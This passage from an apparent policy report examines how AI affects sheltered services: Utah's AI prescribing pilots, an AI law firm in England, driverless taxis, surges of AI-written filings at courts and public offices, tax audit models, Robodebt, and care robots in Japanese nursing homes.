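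The increase is small because the existing trade is small. The number of people in other countries with the right skills is also limited. Jobs that people can do remotely tend to depend heavily on language, persuasion and knowledge of local customs, so someone in Hanoi cannot easily replace a public relations specialist in Seattle.

Software eases all of these constraints. A company can serve another million patients by adding computing power, whereas India needed years to train one more radiologist. Chatbots already have hundreds of millions of users and write fluently in dozens of languages. Baldwin now expects live speech translation to expose English speakers to much tougher competition. In the simulations in the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025), AI could raise trade in services delivered over networks by 42 percent by 2040.

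Even that may be too low. Baldwin and Dingel point out that standard trade models rule out tipping points, and they built one in which a small fall in costs can cause a very large shift, for example if a great many tasks were just short of being worth buying abroad. But cheaper, more fluent software does not remove the barrier that stopped the Indian firm, because a chatbot has not trained in a hospital, passed board exams or obtained a state licence either.

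### Questions that people already take to chatbots

OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people asked ChatGPT about health each day, and about 230 million each week. Users outside the United States are importing a service when they ask. India alone had about 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in February, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Schoolwork is similar. The Pew Research Center reported in February 2026 that 54 percent of American teenagers had used chatbots for help with it. Most used American products, so this was not foreign competition, but British students use the same products. In a 2025 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, 88 percent of British undergraduates had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53 percent a year earlier.

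Good figures on how often people ask AI legal questions are harder to find, but court cases give some indication. By early 2026, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed many hundreds of cases around the world in which people, many of them without a lawyer, had relied on material that AI had made up.

These figures count questions, not lost customers. OpenAI said that about seven in ten health conversations took place outside normal clinic hours, when the alternative was often a web search or waiting for the clinic to open. A chatbot can also bring local doctors patients, for example by advising someone to have a mole checked. Foreign AI can work alongside local staff too. In a World Bank study in Edo State, Nigeria, pupils used Microsoft's Copilot in after-school English sessions supervised by their teachers. After six weeks, they scored about 0.3 standard deviations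 higher than pupils who had not been offered the sessions, a large gain for so short a programme.

### What a licence keeps out

A foreign chatbot can explain what an antibiotic does, what a tenancy law means or how to factor a polynomial, but it cannot by itself write a valid prescription, represent a client in court or award a degree. These acts have legal force only because a country's law grants it, so the law can reserve them for people it has licensed.

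Countries differ in which services they reserve for licensed professionals. In England and Wales anyone may give legal advice, and only certain activities, such as conducting a court case, require authorisation. Many American states also restrict legal advice. In March 2026 the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI for practising law without a licence, after a woman used ChatGPT to try to reopen a case she had settled. Several states have also restricted or banned AI therapy. OpenAI's terms forbid using its products for tailored advice that requires a licence unless a professional is involved, but the company would struggle to enforce this across hundreds of millions of users.

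Governments have more power over a foreign company that has to collect payments locally. VIPKid, a Chinese company, used to connect children in China with tens of thousands of teachers in North America. In 2021 China banned tutoring companies from employing teachers based abroad, and VIPKid soon stopped selling those lessons. Free chatbots are harder to stop. China blocks American ones, but few democracies would filter the internet that way.

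Licences are also a weaker barrier to foreign services inside the European Union. Pharmacies there must generally accept prescriptions from other member states, and EU law treats a remote consultation as taking place where the provider is based. Only a member of a regulated health profession can issue such a prescription, which appears to exclude software. But if one member state let AI choose the treatment as long as a doctor's name was on the prescription, patients in stricter countries might be able to use it legally. Their parliaments could do little to stop this without a change in EU law.

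### Utah's prescribing pilots

American law limits prescribing to licensed professionals, but Utah has begun to make exceptions for AI. A 2024 state law allows its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to waive some rules for companies that want to test AI products. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. According to TownLift's *Utah's new health pilot puts AI in charge of some prescription refills* (2026), the system first verifies that the patient is physically in Utah. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a renewal costs $4.

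A second company, Legion, renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines for patients already taking them. In October, Utah let a third company, Nolla Health, use its AI to write first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). By then the state also had a fourth pilot, and two large local health systems had signed on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

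Each of the first three pilots loosens supervision in stages.

| Pilot | Doctor approves first | Doctor checks afterwards | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic: renewals of common medicines | First 250 renewals in each drug class | Soon after the AI issues the renewal | About 10 percent sampled |
| Legion: renewals of psychiatric medicines | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random monthly sample |
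| Nolla: new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients, with two doctors | Up to 500 patients | 10 percent sampled each month, plus every side effect or escalated case |

At first the AI only drafts for approval. By the last stage it decides, and doctors don't review most of its decisions unless something goes wrong. Legion's AI must agree with doctors more than 98 percent of the time in the first stage and more than 99 percent in the second, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Nolla's targets include 95 percent agreement and no serious harm to any patient, and the state must approve each move to the next stage in writing, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

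Numbers this small can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If Nolla's AI seriously harmed one patient in a thousand, it would still have about a 61 percent chance of treating 500 patients without a single case. That uncertainty may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, but it would be much less acceptable for heart medicines.

Doctors have had limited power to stop the pilots. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, and it reminded the board that its role was advisory. After about three months, the department reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents but did not yet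 have robust evidence of benefits. In July, Doctronic expected to fully automate renewals soon.

Foreign competition does not seem to have caused any of this. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zach Boyd, who runs the AI office, gave the reasons as too few health workers, long waits and high prices. But now that Utah lets AI prescribe, it may find it hard to admit only local companies. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla, which is based in New York, to register to do business in Utah and forbids it to disclaim liability for harm. A foreign-owned company could meet both conditions.

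According to Drug Topics (2026), Doctronic's prescriptions will still carry a doctor's name after the AI starts deciding alone, and the company and its doctors have accepted liability. Injured patients will therefore have somebody to sue, but a doctor's name on a prescription will no longer show that a human made the decision.

The waiver lasts only twelve months, and it does not settle whether federal regulators will treat the software as a medical device that needs their approval. But ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have proposed licensing AI medical services permanently.

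### An AI law firm in England

In England, a firm can use AI to provide legal services, but it still needs a licence. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield, which uses AI to help people and small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The AI can write a polite reminder for £2, send a formal demand for £7.50 and prepare documents for the small claims court.

The regulator's conditions are that the client must approve each step, the AI may not suggest case law, and named solicitors are accountable for everything the firm does. One of the founders, a lawyer, checked every document at first but planned to move to checking samples, much as Utah's pilots do.

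Garfield probably takes little work from solicitors, because few would chase a £500 debt at their usual rates and its clients might otherwise have written off the money. A foreign company could copy the software but would still need authorised people to answer to the English regulator. Responsibility would therefore stay in England, although the model that drafts the letters could run anywhere.

### Driverless taxis

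A foreign company can sell taxi rides even though the rides themselves can't be imported. Taxis used to need local drivers, even when passengers booked through an American app. A driverless service still needs local people to clean, charge and repair the cars, but it employs far fewer people than a service with drivers, and the owner of the software can keep most of what used to be the drivers' pay.

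Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was giving about 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas in February 2026. It planned to open in more than a dozen other cities that year, including London and Tokyo. Chinese companies have moved abroad too. In November 2025 WeRide, working with Uber, began carrying paying passengers in Abu Dhabi with nobody at the wheel. Baidu, which runs large driverless fleets in China, has also expanded to the Gulf.

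Investors can pay for rapid entry. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026. If a company spent $25 to provide each ride and charged $15 to win customers, a billion dollars would cover its losses on 100 million rides, which no local taxi owner could match. So far Waymo has not needed to be the cheapest. In a 2025 price comparison in San Francisco, its average ride cost about $20 and Uber's less than $16, so many passengers were paying extra for a car without a driver.

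Some of the remaining human work has moved abroad as well. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo said that some of the staff who advise its cars in confusing situations work in the Philippines. They respond to requests from the cars but don't drive them. This is close to the remote intelligence that Baldwin described, and it means that part of a very local service is now supplied from abroad.

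Several governments have kept driverless taxis out or tried to:

- **New York State.** Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited services outside New York City in January 2026. She withdrew the plan a month later because it lacked support in the legislature. Drivers' groups and unions had opposed it, mainly to protect jobs.
- **Boston.** City councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every vehicle, citing jobs and safety.
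- **India.** The transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said in 2023 that he would never allow driverless cars because they would put so many drivers out of work.
- **The United States.** A federal rule bans Chinese driving software in new cars from the 2027 model year, on grounds of national security. It keeps Chinese taxi fleets out but does nothing for American drivers who compete with Waymo.

San Francisco had less success limiting driverless cars. Its officials complained in 2023 that the cars were blocking fire engines, but California's regulator let the companies expand. A city can keep a limit only if it can issue the permits itself. In London, by contrast, a driverless service that works like a taxi needs the consent of the local licensing authority.

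As in other sheltered domains, residents bear most of the harm from these limits, through higher fares and perhaps more injuries. By Waymo's count, its cars had about 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance on the same roads. If driverless cars do as well elsewhere, the strongest demand to lift the bans may come from residents who want safer streets. A ban can also hurt an exposed industry. Indian companies, for example, will find it harder to develop driverless cars for export if they can't run them at home.

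### The parts that stay sheltered

Foreign AI can take over some of the tasks in each of these services, but the law or the physical nature of the work protects others.

| Service | What foreign AI can supply | What stays sheltered by law | What stays sheltered by its physical nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Explanations, possible diagnoses, treatment plans | Prescribing | Examinations, surgery, nursing |
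| Law | Advice and drafts | Conducting a case and speaking in court | Very little |
| Teaching | Explanations, exercises, feedback | Awarding qualifications | Looking after children |
| Taxis | Driving software and remote advice | Permission to operate | Cleaning, charging and repairing cars |

Clients who use unlicensed AI can take away much of a professional's work, even if the law still reserves some tasks for license holders. Suppose a small law firm sells 100 hours a month at €200 an hour, of which 70 are advice and drafting and 30 are court work that only a lawyer may do. Its fixed costs are €12,000, so it earns €8,000. If its clients take half of the advice and drafting to a foreign chatbot, revenue falls to €13,000 and profit to €1,000. To earn €8,000 again, the firm would have to charge about €308 for each of the remaining 65 hours, which would send more clients to the chatbot. If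 the firm closes, its town may have no lawyer left to do the court work.

A public clinic, by contrast, does not need to sell consultations to survive, and if chatbots answer simple questions well, its doctors have more time for people who need an examination. The greater danger is that the doctor's decision becomes a formality. A patient who arrives with a chatbot's diagnosis and asks for a particular drug may get the drug from a doctor who has only ten minutes for the appointment, and the records would show an ordinary human prescription.

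Without a treaty, a government can reserve the final decision in these professions for humans, as it can for building permits, but it has little control over the advice people get beforehand. How much they rely on that advice depends partly on how easily they can reach a professional. The Utah Department of Commerce estimates that shortages leave up to 500,000 of the state's residents without adequate access to mental health care. Many of them can use a chatbot regardless of who the state allows to prescribe.

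## Tax offices, police and courts facing people who use AI

A benefits office has no foreign competitor, but its claimants can now have a chatbot write an appeal in a few minutes. Adversarial pressure is pressure on a public body to automate because the people or firms it deals with have automated. It can come from a fraudster with many invented identities or from an honest claimant who could not have written a legal letter alone.

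Suppose an office receives 950 cases a month and can close 1,000. Then AI makes filing easier, and 1,300 arrive a month. The backlog grows by 300 a month, so after a year 3,600 cases are waiting, and a new one waits more than three and a half months before anyone opens it.

The office could hire 30 percent more staff. It could charge a fee or restrict filing to reduce the number of filings by 23 percent. Or it could use AI to cut the average time per case from 60 minutes to 46. This needs only modest delegation, since software that summarises the file and drafts the routine paragraphs might save those 14 minutes while a person still decides. But if 10,000 cases arrived each month, the same staff would have six minutes for each, and their decisions would become a formality whatever the law required.

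The time each filing takes to handle matters as much as the number of filings. If AI makes every case take 20 percent longer to read, the office closes only 833 cases a month and falls behind even at the old rate of 950 filings. If instead the 350 extra filings are so weak that an official can reject each in ten minutes, they take up about 58 hours a month and the backlog hardly grows.

### How much AI has added to the queue

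*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) identifies 84 surges in requests, across 11 countries, that an official or a reputable source had blamed on AI. This method probably misses many surges, and it cannot prove that AI caused any of them. In 87 percent of the cases, AI only made legal-sounding text easier to write, and people did the rest by hand. Requests became more complex in 90 percent of the cases and more numerous in 60 percent. Some German social courts, which hear benefits disputes, largely attributed a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-written claims, and some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

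The best figures come from American federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied about 4.6 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share in which someone had no lawyer stayed near 11 percent from 2005 to 2022 and reached 16.8 percent in 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, and people had filed another 29,323 in 2026 by May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). The share rose in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing a good complaint is much of the work, but barely moved in patent and securities cases.

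By the second quarter of 2025, a case without a lawyer also produced 23.3 docket entries (motions, responses, orders and so on) in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. Because there were more cases too, the total per court rose 158 percent. The cases took no longer to finish, so the courts seem to have absorbed the work so far, though they might have done so by giving each document less attention.

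Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy cannot show that AI caused the rise, as they concede. It points out that filings began to climb in 2021, before ChatGPT, and suggests that household debt and weaker federal enforcement drove people to court. Debt is the weaker explanation, because people who fall behind on their debts mostly get sued, while almost all the growth came from plaintiffs and the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. Weaker enforcement could well have led more plaintiffs to sue in 2025, but the share had already jumped in 2024.

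AI does not seem to help these plaintiffs win. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) used sentence length and vocabulary to identify complaints that AI had probably helped write. These complaints cited far more law than those from before ChatGPT. But among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of other recent complaints, and more of them ended before the defendant answered. Some of the extra cases may therefore take closer to ten minutes than an hour, although a judge still has to read a polished complaint to find out that it has no merit.

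Nobody knows exactly how much of this text AI writes. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026. But one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

### Answers that do not need AI

Governments responded in just over half of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. They made filing harder in 14 cases, made small changes to the service in 13, and introduced AI tools in 21. Nearly all of these tools handled a single step, such as sorting public comments or spotting fake medical certificates.

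Fees can sharply reduce demand. When Ireland began charging €15 for most freedom-of-information requests in 2003, requests fell by about half within a year, more than enough to clear the queue in the example. But many of the people it deterred were journalists, and Ireland abolished the fee in 2014. Fees deter fewer people when more is at stake. Suing in an American federal court costs $405, yet the number of plaintiffs without lawyers grew, and Cohen-Sasson found that the share of them who had the fee waived fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent. This implies that about three quarters of the growth came from people who paid.

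Fees also don't limit the length of complaints. British public bodies have received at least one that ran to 200 pages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. London's transport authority received a record 4,769 information requests in a year, but that was only 5 percent above the previous peak, so length may be the bigger problem there. Some bodies have set word limits or require a fixed form. Wiltshire's council is considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies. Hiring more staff is harder because the workload has grown without any extra budget, as TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports.

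Courts can also restrict individual filers. In November 2026, a Florida appeals court prohibited a disbarred lawyer from filing his own papers in his case after he had "flooded" a lower court with documents, many of them AI-generated (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). A month earlier, a judge in British Columbia warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to such filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). Orders like Florida's stop the most prolific filers, but 79 percent of the AI-flagged complaints in Cohen-Sasson's study came from people who had not appeared in the data before.

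Identity checks work better against invented people. California's community colleges reported 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024, according to the Associated Press. Fraudsters enrolled fake students and collected their financial aid, sometimes using AI to do enough coursework to keep them enrolled. In June 2025 the US Department of Education told colleges to check a government ID, in person or on a live video call, for many first-time applicants for aid. These checks require staff time but very little AI.

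A government can also make mass filing less profitable. In the Netherlands, firms were challenging property tax valuations on behalf of owners and earning their income from the fees. A reform therefore stopped the firms from collecting fees on certain kinds of request, but owners can still object.

Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to be enough in most cases. They worry mainly about fairness, because fees and trips to an office deter poor and vulnerable people most. A government might therefore prefer AI even when it could clear the queue without it.

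### What courts let software do

Brazil's courts had about 80 million pending cases at the end of 2024, and their backlog gave them a strong reason to automate long before litigants had chatbots. The Supreme Federal Court began developing a system called Victor in 2018 to match appeals with legal questions it had already taken up. In December 2024 it introduced MARIA, which drafts summaries and reports.

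Judges still formally make the decisions. In 2023 the National Council of Justice, which oversees the Brazilian courts, investigated a federal judge whose ruling cited precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The judge blamed a member of his staff. The council's Resolution 615, issued in March 2025, lets judges use generative AI as an aid but requires human supervision and holds them fully responsible for what they sign. This would not have stopped the false precedents if the judge had signed the ruling without reading it. The resolution also bans systems that predict from someone's personal traits whether they will commit a crime.

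China has gone further with drafting. Since June 2024, a court in Shenzhen has used a language model at most stages of civil cases, from registering a claim to drafting the judgment. Heavy caseloads are one reason for courts to want this help, as Chinese judges closed an average of 357 cases each in 2023. The Supreme People's Court ruled in 2022 that AI must not decide cases in place of a judge, however advanced it becomes. But some Chinese courts also have software that warns when a draft judgment departs from earlier rulings in similar cases. A judge whose superiors can see that warning has a good reason to change the draft. This fits the incentive that Kulveit and colleagues call enhanced control, which can exist without foreign competition or litigants who use chatbots.

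Estonia never built the "robot judge" it is famous for. In 2019 the magazine Wired reported that the country was planning one for claims below €7,000, and many articles and lectures repeated the story. In 2022 Estonia's justice ministry denied that it was developing one. The ministry was looking for procedural steps to automate, particularly in the payment order procedure, which handles undisputed debts. If the debtor objects, the claim leaves that procedure, and a creditor who wants to pursue it needs a human judge. Estonian courts also use software to transcribe hearings.

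These courts have delegated sorting and drafting to AI. AI-written filings have not forced any of their judges to give up deciding cases, although some judges may sign drafts with little scrutiny.

### Commercial parties can choose another forum

The part of the justice system that handles international commercial disputes does face foreign competition. A Brazilian mining company and a Korean steelmaker can agree to settle their disputes in London, Paris or Singapore, or to use a private arbitrator instead of a court. France and the Netherlands opened English-language chambers for international commercial cases in 2018 and 2019, partly to attract this work.

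Arbitration bodies now also use AI to compete. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing. It analyses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs. Both sides must agree to use it. Arbitrus, an American start-up, offers arbitration without a human arbitrator.

An arbitration award is of little use if no court will enforce it. More than 170 countries have joined a 1958 convention that requires their courts to enforce foreign awards, with exceptions such as public policy. It is still unclear how judges will treat an award made by AI. French law requires the arbitrator in a domestic case to be a human being. A country that applied such a rule to international cases could lose some of them if AI awards become easy to enforce elsewhere, but parties with a billion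 dollars at stake may prefer an arbitrator they know and trust. People accused of theft or fighting for custody of a child can't take their case to Singapore, so a limit on AI in criminal and family courts would not face this competition.

### Choosing which taxpayers to audit

Tax authorities used software to choose audits decades before taxpayers had AI. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates that Americans failed to pay on time $688 billion of the tax they owed for 2021, so choosing audits better could raise a lot of revenue. The agency listed 126 uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, but the Government Accountability Office found that 61 percent of them were still in development.

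The IRS used an AI model to examine more than 282,000 tax returns from large partnerships for 2021. The model flagged 1,617, and the IRS chose 150 of those for closer review, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *The IRS Is Missing the Biggest Offenders*. The IRS eventually selected 82 partnerships for audit. Of the first 36 audits to finish, 92 percent led to no change in the return, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS watchdog cites resource limits, duplication in partnership audits*. Among all partnership audits for the same tax year, 47 percent led to no change, according to the agency's inspector general, TIGTA (2026).

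Audits that find nothing probably finish first, so the comparison understates how well the model performs. But if the remaining audits show the same pattern, the model will have done worse than the usual methods. TIGTA (2025) points out that auditing someone who paid correctly wastes the agency's time and burdens the taxpayer. If software had issued tax bills without an auditor, many of those partnerships might have received bills for tax they did not owe.

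The IRS also lost many staff in 2025, including 63 people in one research group who had worked on AI. An official said it might shelve a model that flags returns because the agency "may no longer have staff to conduct the audits", FedScoop reported. The shortage of auditors has made the model less useful and has led to fewer audits rather than automatic ones.

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, has run a system called Connect since 2010. It compares tax returns with other information, such as bank interest and property records, and staff decide whether to open an inquiry. Taxpayers can find it hard to learn what part AI plays. In August 2025 a tribunal ordered the authority to say whether it had used AI when checking claims for research tax relief, which it had previously refused to confirm or deny.

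### Crimes that leave only seconds to respond

Europol, the EU's police agency, reported in March 2025 that AI helps criminal gangs write convincing messages in many languages, imitate real people and automate their attacks. It also warned that autonomous AI might one day run criminal networks. The assessment draws on what investigators across Europe have seen, but it does not estimate how many crimes AI has caused or made worse.

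Police can often respond to criminals who use AI without delegating much to AI themselves. In February 2025 Europol coordinated 25 arrests in an investigation of AI-generated images of child abuse. The case began with a Danish man who ran a website for the images, and police then traced people who had paid to use it. London's police use AI to find suspects. They scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests, but an officer decides whether to stop someone. There is no sign that the police introduced the scheme because criminals were using AI.

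Fraud detection relies more heavily on software. The US Treasury said that machine learning helped it recover $1 billion in cheque fraud in the 2024 financial year. Britain's government said in September 2025 that it had recovered a record £480 million from fraud in a year, and credited data matching and AI. About £186 million of that came from fraud during the pandemic. Neither government has shown how much it would have recovered without AI.

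FINRA, which polices American brokers, processes hundreds of billions of orders, quotes and trades a day. Reading 300 billion at one a second would take about ten million people working eight-hour shifts. Traders' own automation has forced FINRA to let software do the searching. Its staff still investigate the alerts and bring the cases, which can take months.

EU banks must now be able to complete an instant transfer in euros within ten seconds, so only software can stop a suspicious one. Public bodies have more time, but they also use software to stop suspicious payments. The IRS uses filters to hold refunds when a return looks like identity theft, until the taxpayer proves who they are. According to the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office inside the IRS, more than half of the returns these filters stopped in several recent years were legitimate.

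| Task | What the software does | Who decides | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax audits | Ranks returns | An auditor | Months or years |
| Court cases | Sorts, summarises and drafts | A judge | Weeks or months |
| Market surveillance | Finds suspicious trades | Investigators, then a hearing | Months |
| Suspicious tax refunds | Holds the payment | Software at first, staff if the taxpayer responds | Days or weeks |
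| Instant bank transfers | Blocks the payment | Software | Seconds |

Tax offices, police and courts facing adversaries who use AI need to let a machine decide only when a person would be too late. Even then, the machine usually only needs to pause a payment, and a legislature could require a person to confirm the pause within, for example, three days. Accusing someone of fraud or demanding money back is never so urgent that it can't wait for a person.

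### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal

Australia automated such demands anyway. From 2015 its government looked for people who had been overpaid benefits by comparing the income they had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. The scheme, known as Robodebt, spread the annual income evenly over the year. If a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, her annual income of A$26,000 averaged A$1,000 a fortnight. The system therefore counted A$1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight she was on benefits, when she had earned nothing. She then had to find old payslips to disprove the debt.

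The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. In November 2019 it conceded in court that one of these debts was invalid, and in 2020 it promised refunds. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Robodebt used simple arithmetic. Better AI might have noticed the mistake, but officials had legal advice before the scheme began that averaging was a problem, and the government wanted the savings.

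In the Netherlands, officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many to repay years of childcare benefits, often because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 a model helped choose which applications to check, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official then reviewed each selected application by hand without knowing why the model had selected it. Some parents lost their homes, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

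The Dutch model only sorted applications, so it would comply with most rules that require a human decision. Much of the harm came from a strict reading of the law, under which a parent who broke one condition could lose the whole benefit. The Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019. Human review therefore gave parents little protection, because the reviewers knew too little and the courts required such strict compliance.

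Both countries changed their rules afterwards. The Dutch parliament let officials reduce repayments that would be out of proportion to the mistake. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its unlawful use of nationality data, and in 2023 it also began coordinating the oversight of algorithms. In Australia, the royal commission recommended a general law on automated decisions, and the government began consulting on one in late 2024. From December 10, 2026, a narrower rule requires organisations covered by the Privacy Act to disclose in their privacy policies which kinds of important decisions computers make or substantially help to make.

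Britain had a smaller failure of this kind in 2025. Its tax authority stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested they had left the country permanently. Many had only been on holiday, and the records had missed their return. The authority apologised and said it would check its own employment records before stopping payments. It already had most of the information it needed, and neither foreign rivals nor fraudsters using AI had prevented it from asking the parents first.

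## Care of older people

Nursing homes face little international competition, because few people move abroad in old age and carers have to be where the residents live. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) describes such work as "virtually non-offshorable". Japanese nursing homes don't compete with one another on price either, because the government sets their fees. The main kinds of home must be non-profit, and homes for long-term residents are about 97 percent full. Despite this weak competition, Japan has subsidised the development of care robots since 2013, and some prefectures have helped homes to buy them since 2015, because the country has more old people every year and fewer people of working age.

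Fixed fees also prevent Japanese nursing homes from raising their prices when wages rise elsewhere, which Aukrust's sheltered firms can do. Cost disease therefore shows up as deficits and unfilled jobs. In a health ministry survey, 38.3 percent of care facilities made a loss in fiscal 2025, and the average profit margin at special nursing homes, the most common kind, was 0.7 percent, according to *Deficits Reported at Nearly 40 Pct of Care Facilities in Japan* (2026).

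### How many carers will be missing

Japan had 2.126 million care workers at the latest count and will need about 2.72 million in 2040, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *介護人材確保に向けた処遇改善等* (2026), a set of slides on care workers' pay. That is 570,000 more than Japan had in 2022, a difference many people call a shortage. The shortage in 2040 would be that large if the workforce stayed at its 2022 size, but the workforce has since shrunk by about 28,000. In June 2026 there were 3.76 openings for each applicant in care jobs nationally and more than eight in Tokyo, compared with 1.01 across all jobs.

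Germany's figures include hospital nurses, so they are not comparable with Japan's. The country had about 1.8 million care and nursing employees in 2025, according to the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Arbeitsmarktsituation in Pflegeberufen*. The Federal Statistical Office projected in 2024 that Germany would lack 280,000 to 690,000 of these workers by 2049, as the job portal Medi-Karriere reported. Nursing homes would need 39 percent more staff than in 2019 and home-care services 60 percent more, according to the nursing council Deutscher Pflegerat (2025). The low and high estimates of the shortage differ by 410,000, more than half of the high estimate, because the low one assumes that care keeps attracting a growing share of workers, as it did in the 2010s, and the high one assumes that it does not.

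Japan now has just over five workers for each person aged 80 or older, and Germany has seven or eight. The ratio will fall in both countries. Official Japanese projections imply about 2.5 workers for each person over 75 in 2040, down from about 3.5 around 2020. Health care and welfare would then need 19 percent of all workers, up from 12.5 percent in 2018, according to slides that the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare published in September 2025. Such projections can overstate the shortage of workers. In the one behind these figures, about 63.5 million people would be working in 2025, but the actual number was about 68 million because more women and older people took jobs. The official estimate of carers needed in 2040 is also lower than the ministry's earlier figure of 2.8 million.

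### Ageing and automation

Countries that age faster have more robots and more patents for automation technology. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, attribute this to a shortage of middle-aged workers, who do most of the manual work in production. When these workers become scarce, their wages rise, and it becomes profitable to develop and buy machines that can replace them. As they predicted, the link was stronger in industries that rely more on middle-aged workers and in those where machines can do more of the work.

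Care clearly meets the first of these conditions, since the average Japanese care worker is 45 and the average home-visit carer is 51. Whether it meets the second is much less clear. The evidence is mostly about industrial robots, which weld and lift identical parts in a space built for them, and a frail person who is afraid of falling is much harder to handle. A factory that cannot find workers also loses orders to foreign rivals, while a nursing home with the same problem gets a longer waiting list. Ageing may therefore push exporters to automate faster than care homes do, even when both are equally short of staff.

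### What robots did in nursing homes

Eggleston and colleagues studied 857 Japanese nursing homes in 2017, when 26 percent of them used some kind of robot. The most common kind was a monitor that detects when a resident has left the bed or fallen. Far fewer homes had machines for lifting people, and only 2.8 percent had robots that talk to residents.

The study used differences in subsidies between prefectures to estimate how robots affected staffing, because a home might buy robots when it is well managed or when it is desperate for staff, which would make a direct comparison of homes with and without robots misleading. Prefectures typically paid half the price of a robot, up to about $1,000, but some planned to subsidise many robots and others none, although their labour markets were similar. If homes in the more generous prefectures had more robots and also more staff, the robots probably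 caused the difference in staffing.

By this method, adopting robots led to 28 percent more care workers and 39 percent more nurses. All the increase came from workers on flexible, often part-time contracts, whose number roughly doubled. Managers were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

The survey did not record hours, so these results do not show that residents got more care. An average home had 80 staff, and the estimates imply about 21 more. But revenue did not grow measurably, and a home with fixed fees probably could not pay 21 extra people unless many worked short shifts. Twelve part-timers working 30 hours a week provide the same 360 hours as 24 working 15. The robots may have made it easier to split the work into shorter shifts, which could attract people who would not take a full-time job. That would help homes recruit without reducing the amount of human work they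 need.

A later study with overlapping authors, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, followed homes from 2020 to 2022 and did look at residents. Homes with robots restrained residents less often and had fewer residents with pressure ulcers, and their carers spent more of their effort on tasks that need human touch. These are correlations, and better-run homes may do better on these measures anyway. Lee and colleagues also point out that robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls.

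The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home with 80 residents and 37 care staff. The home tried a lifting machine called Hug, a robotic seal called Paro and a humanoid called Pepper. The robots gave the carers more tasks, made parts of the job less skilled and raised costs. In Wright and Danely's *Relatives and Robots*, Wright calls the attempts to introduce them at this home a failure. Staff and managers elsewhere told him that homes had largely stopped using such robots within a few months.

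Wright studied only one home but could see work that a survey of managers would miss, such as charging a robot or standing next to it while it leads an exercise class. The two accounts also cover different machines. Most homes with robots had bed monitors, the kind that Lee and colleagues linked most strongly to higher employment and retention, but none of Wright's three robots was a bed monitor. Even monitors help only some staff. In a Japanese government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 32 percent of workers who had used them said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms.

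### Five things a home can delegate

Whether a machine in a care home takes over a decision depends on the task.

| Part of care | What the machine does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting | Bears the resident's weight | A carer |
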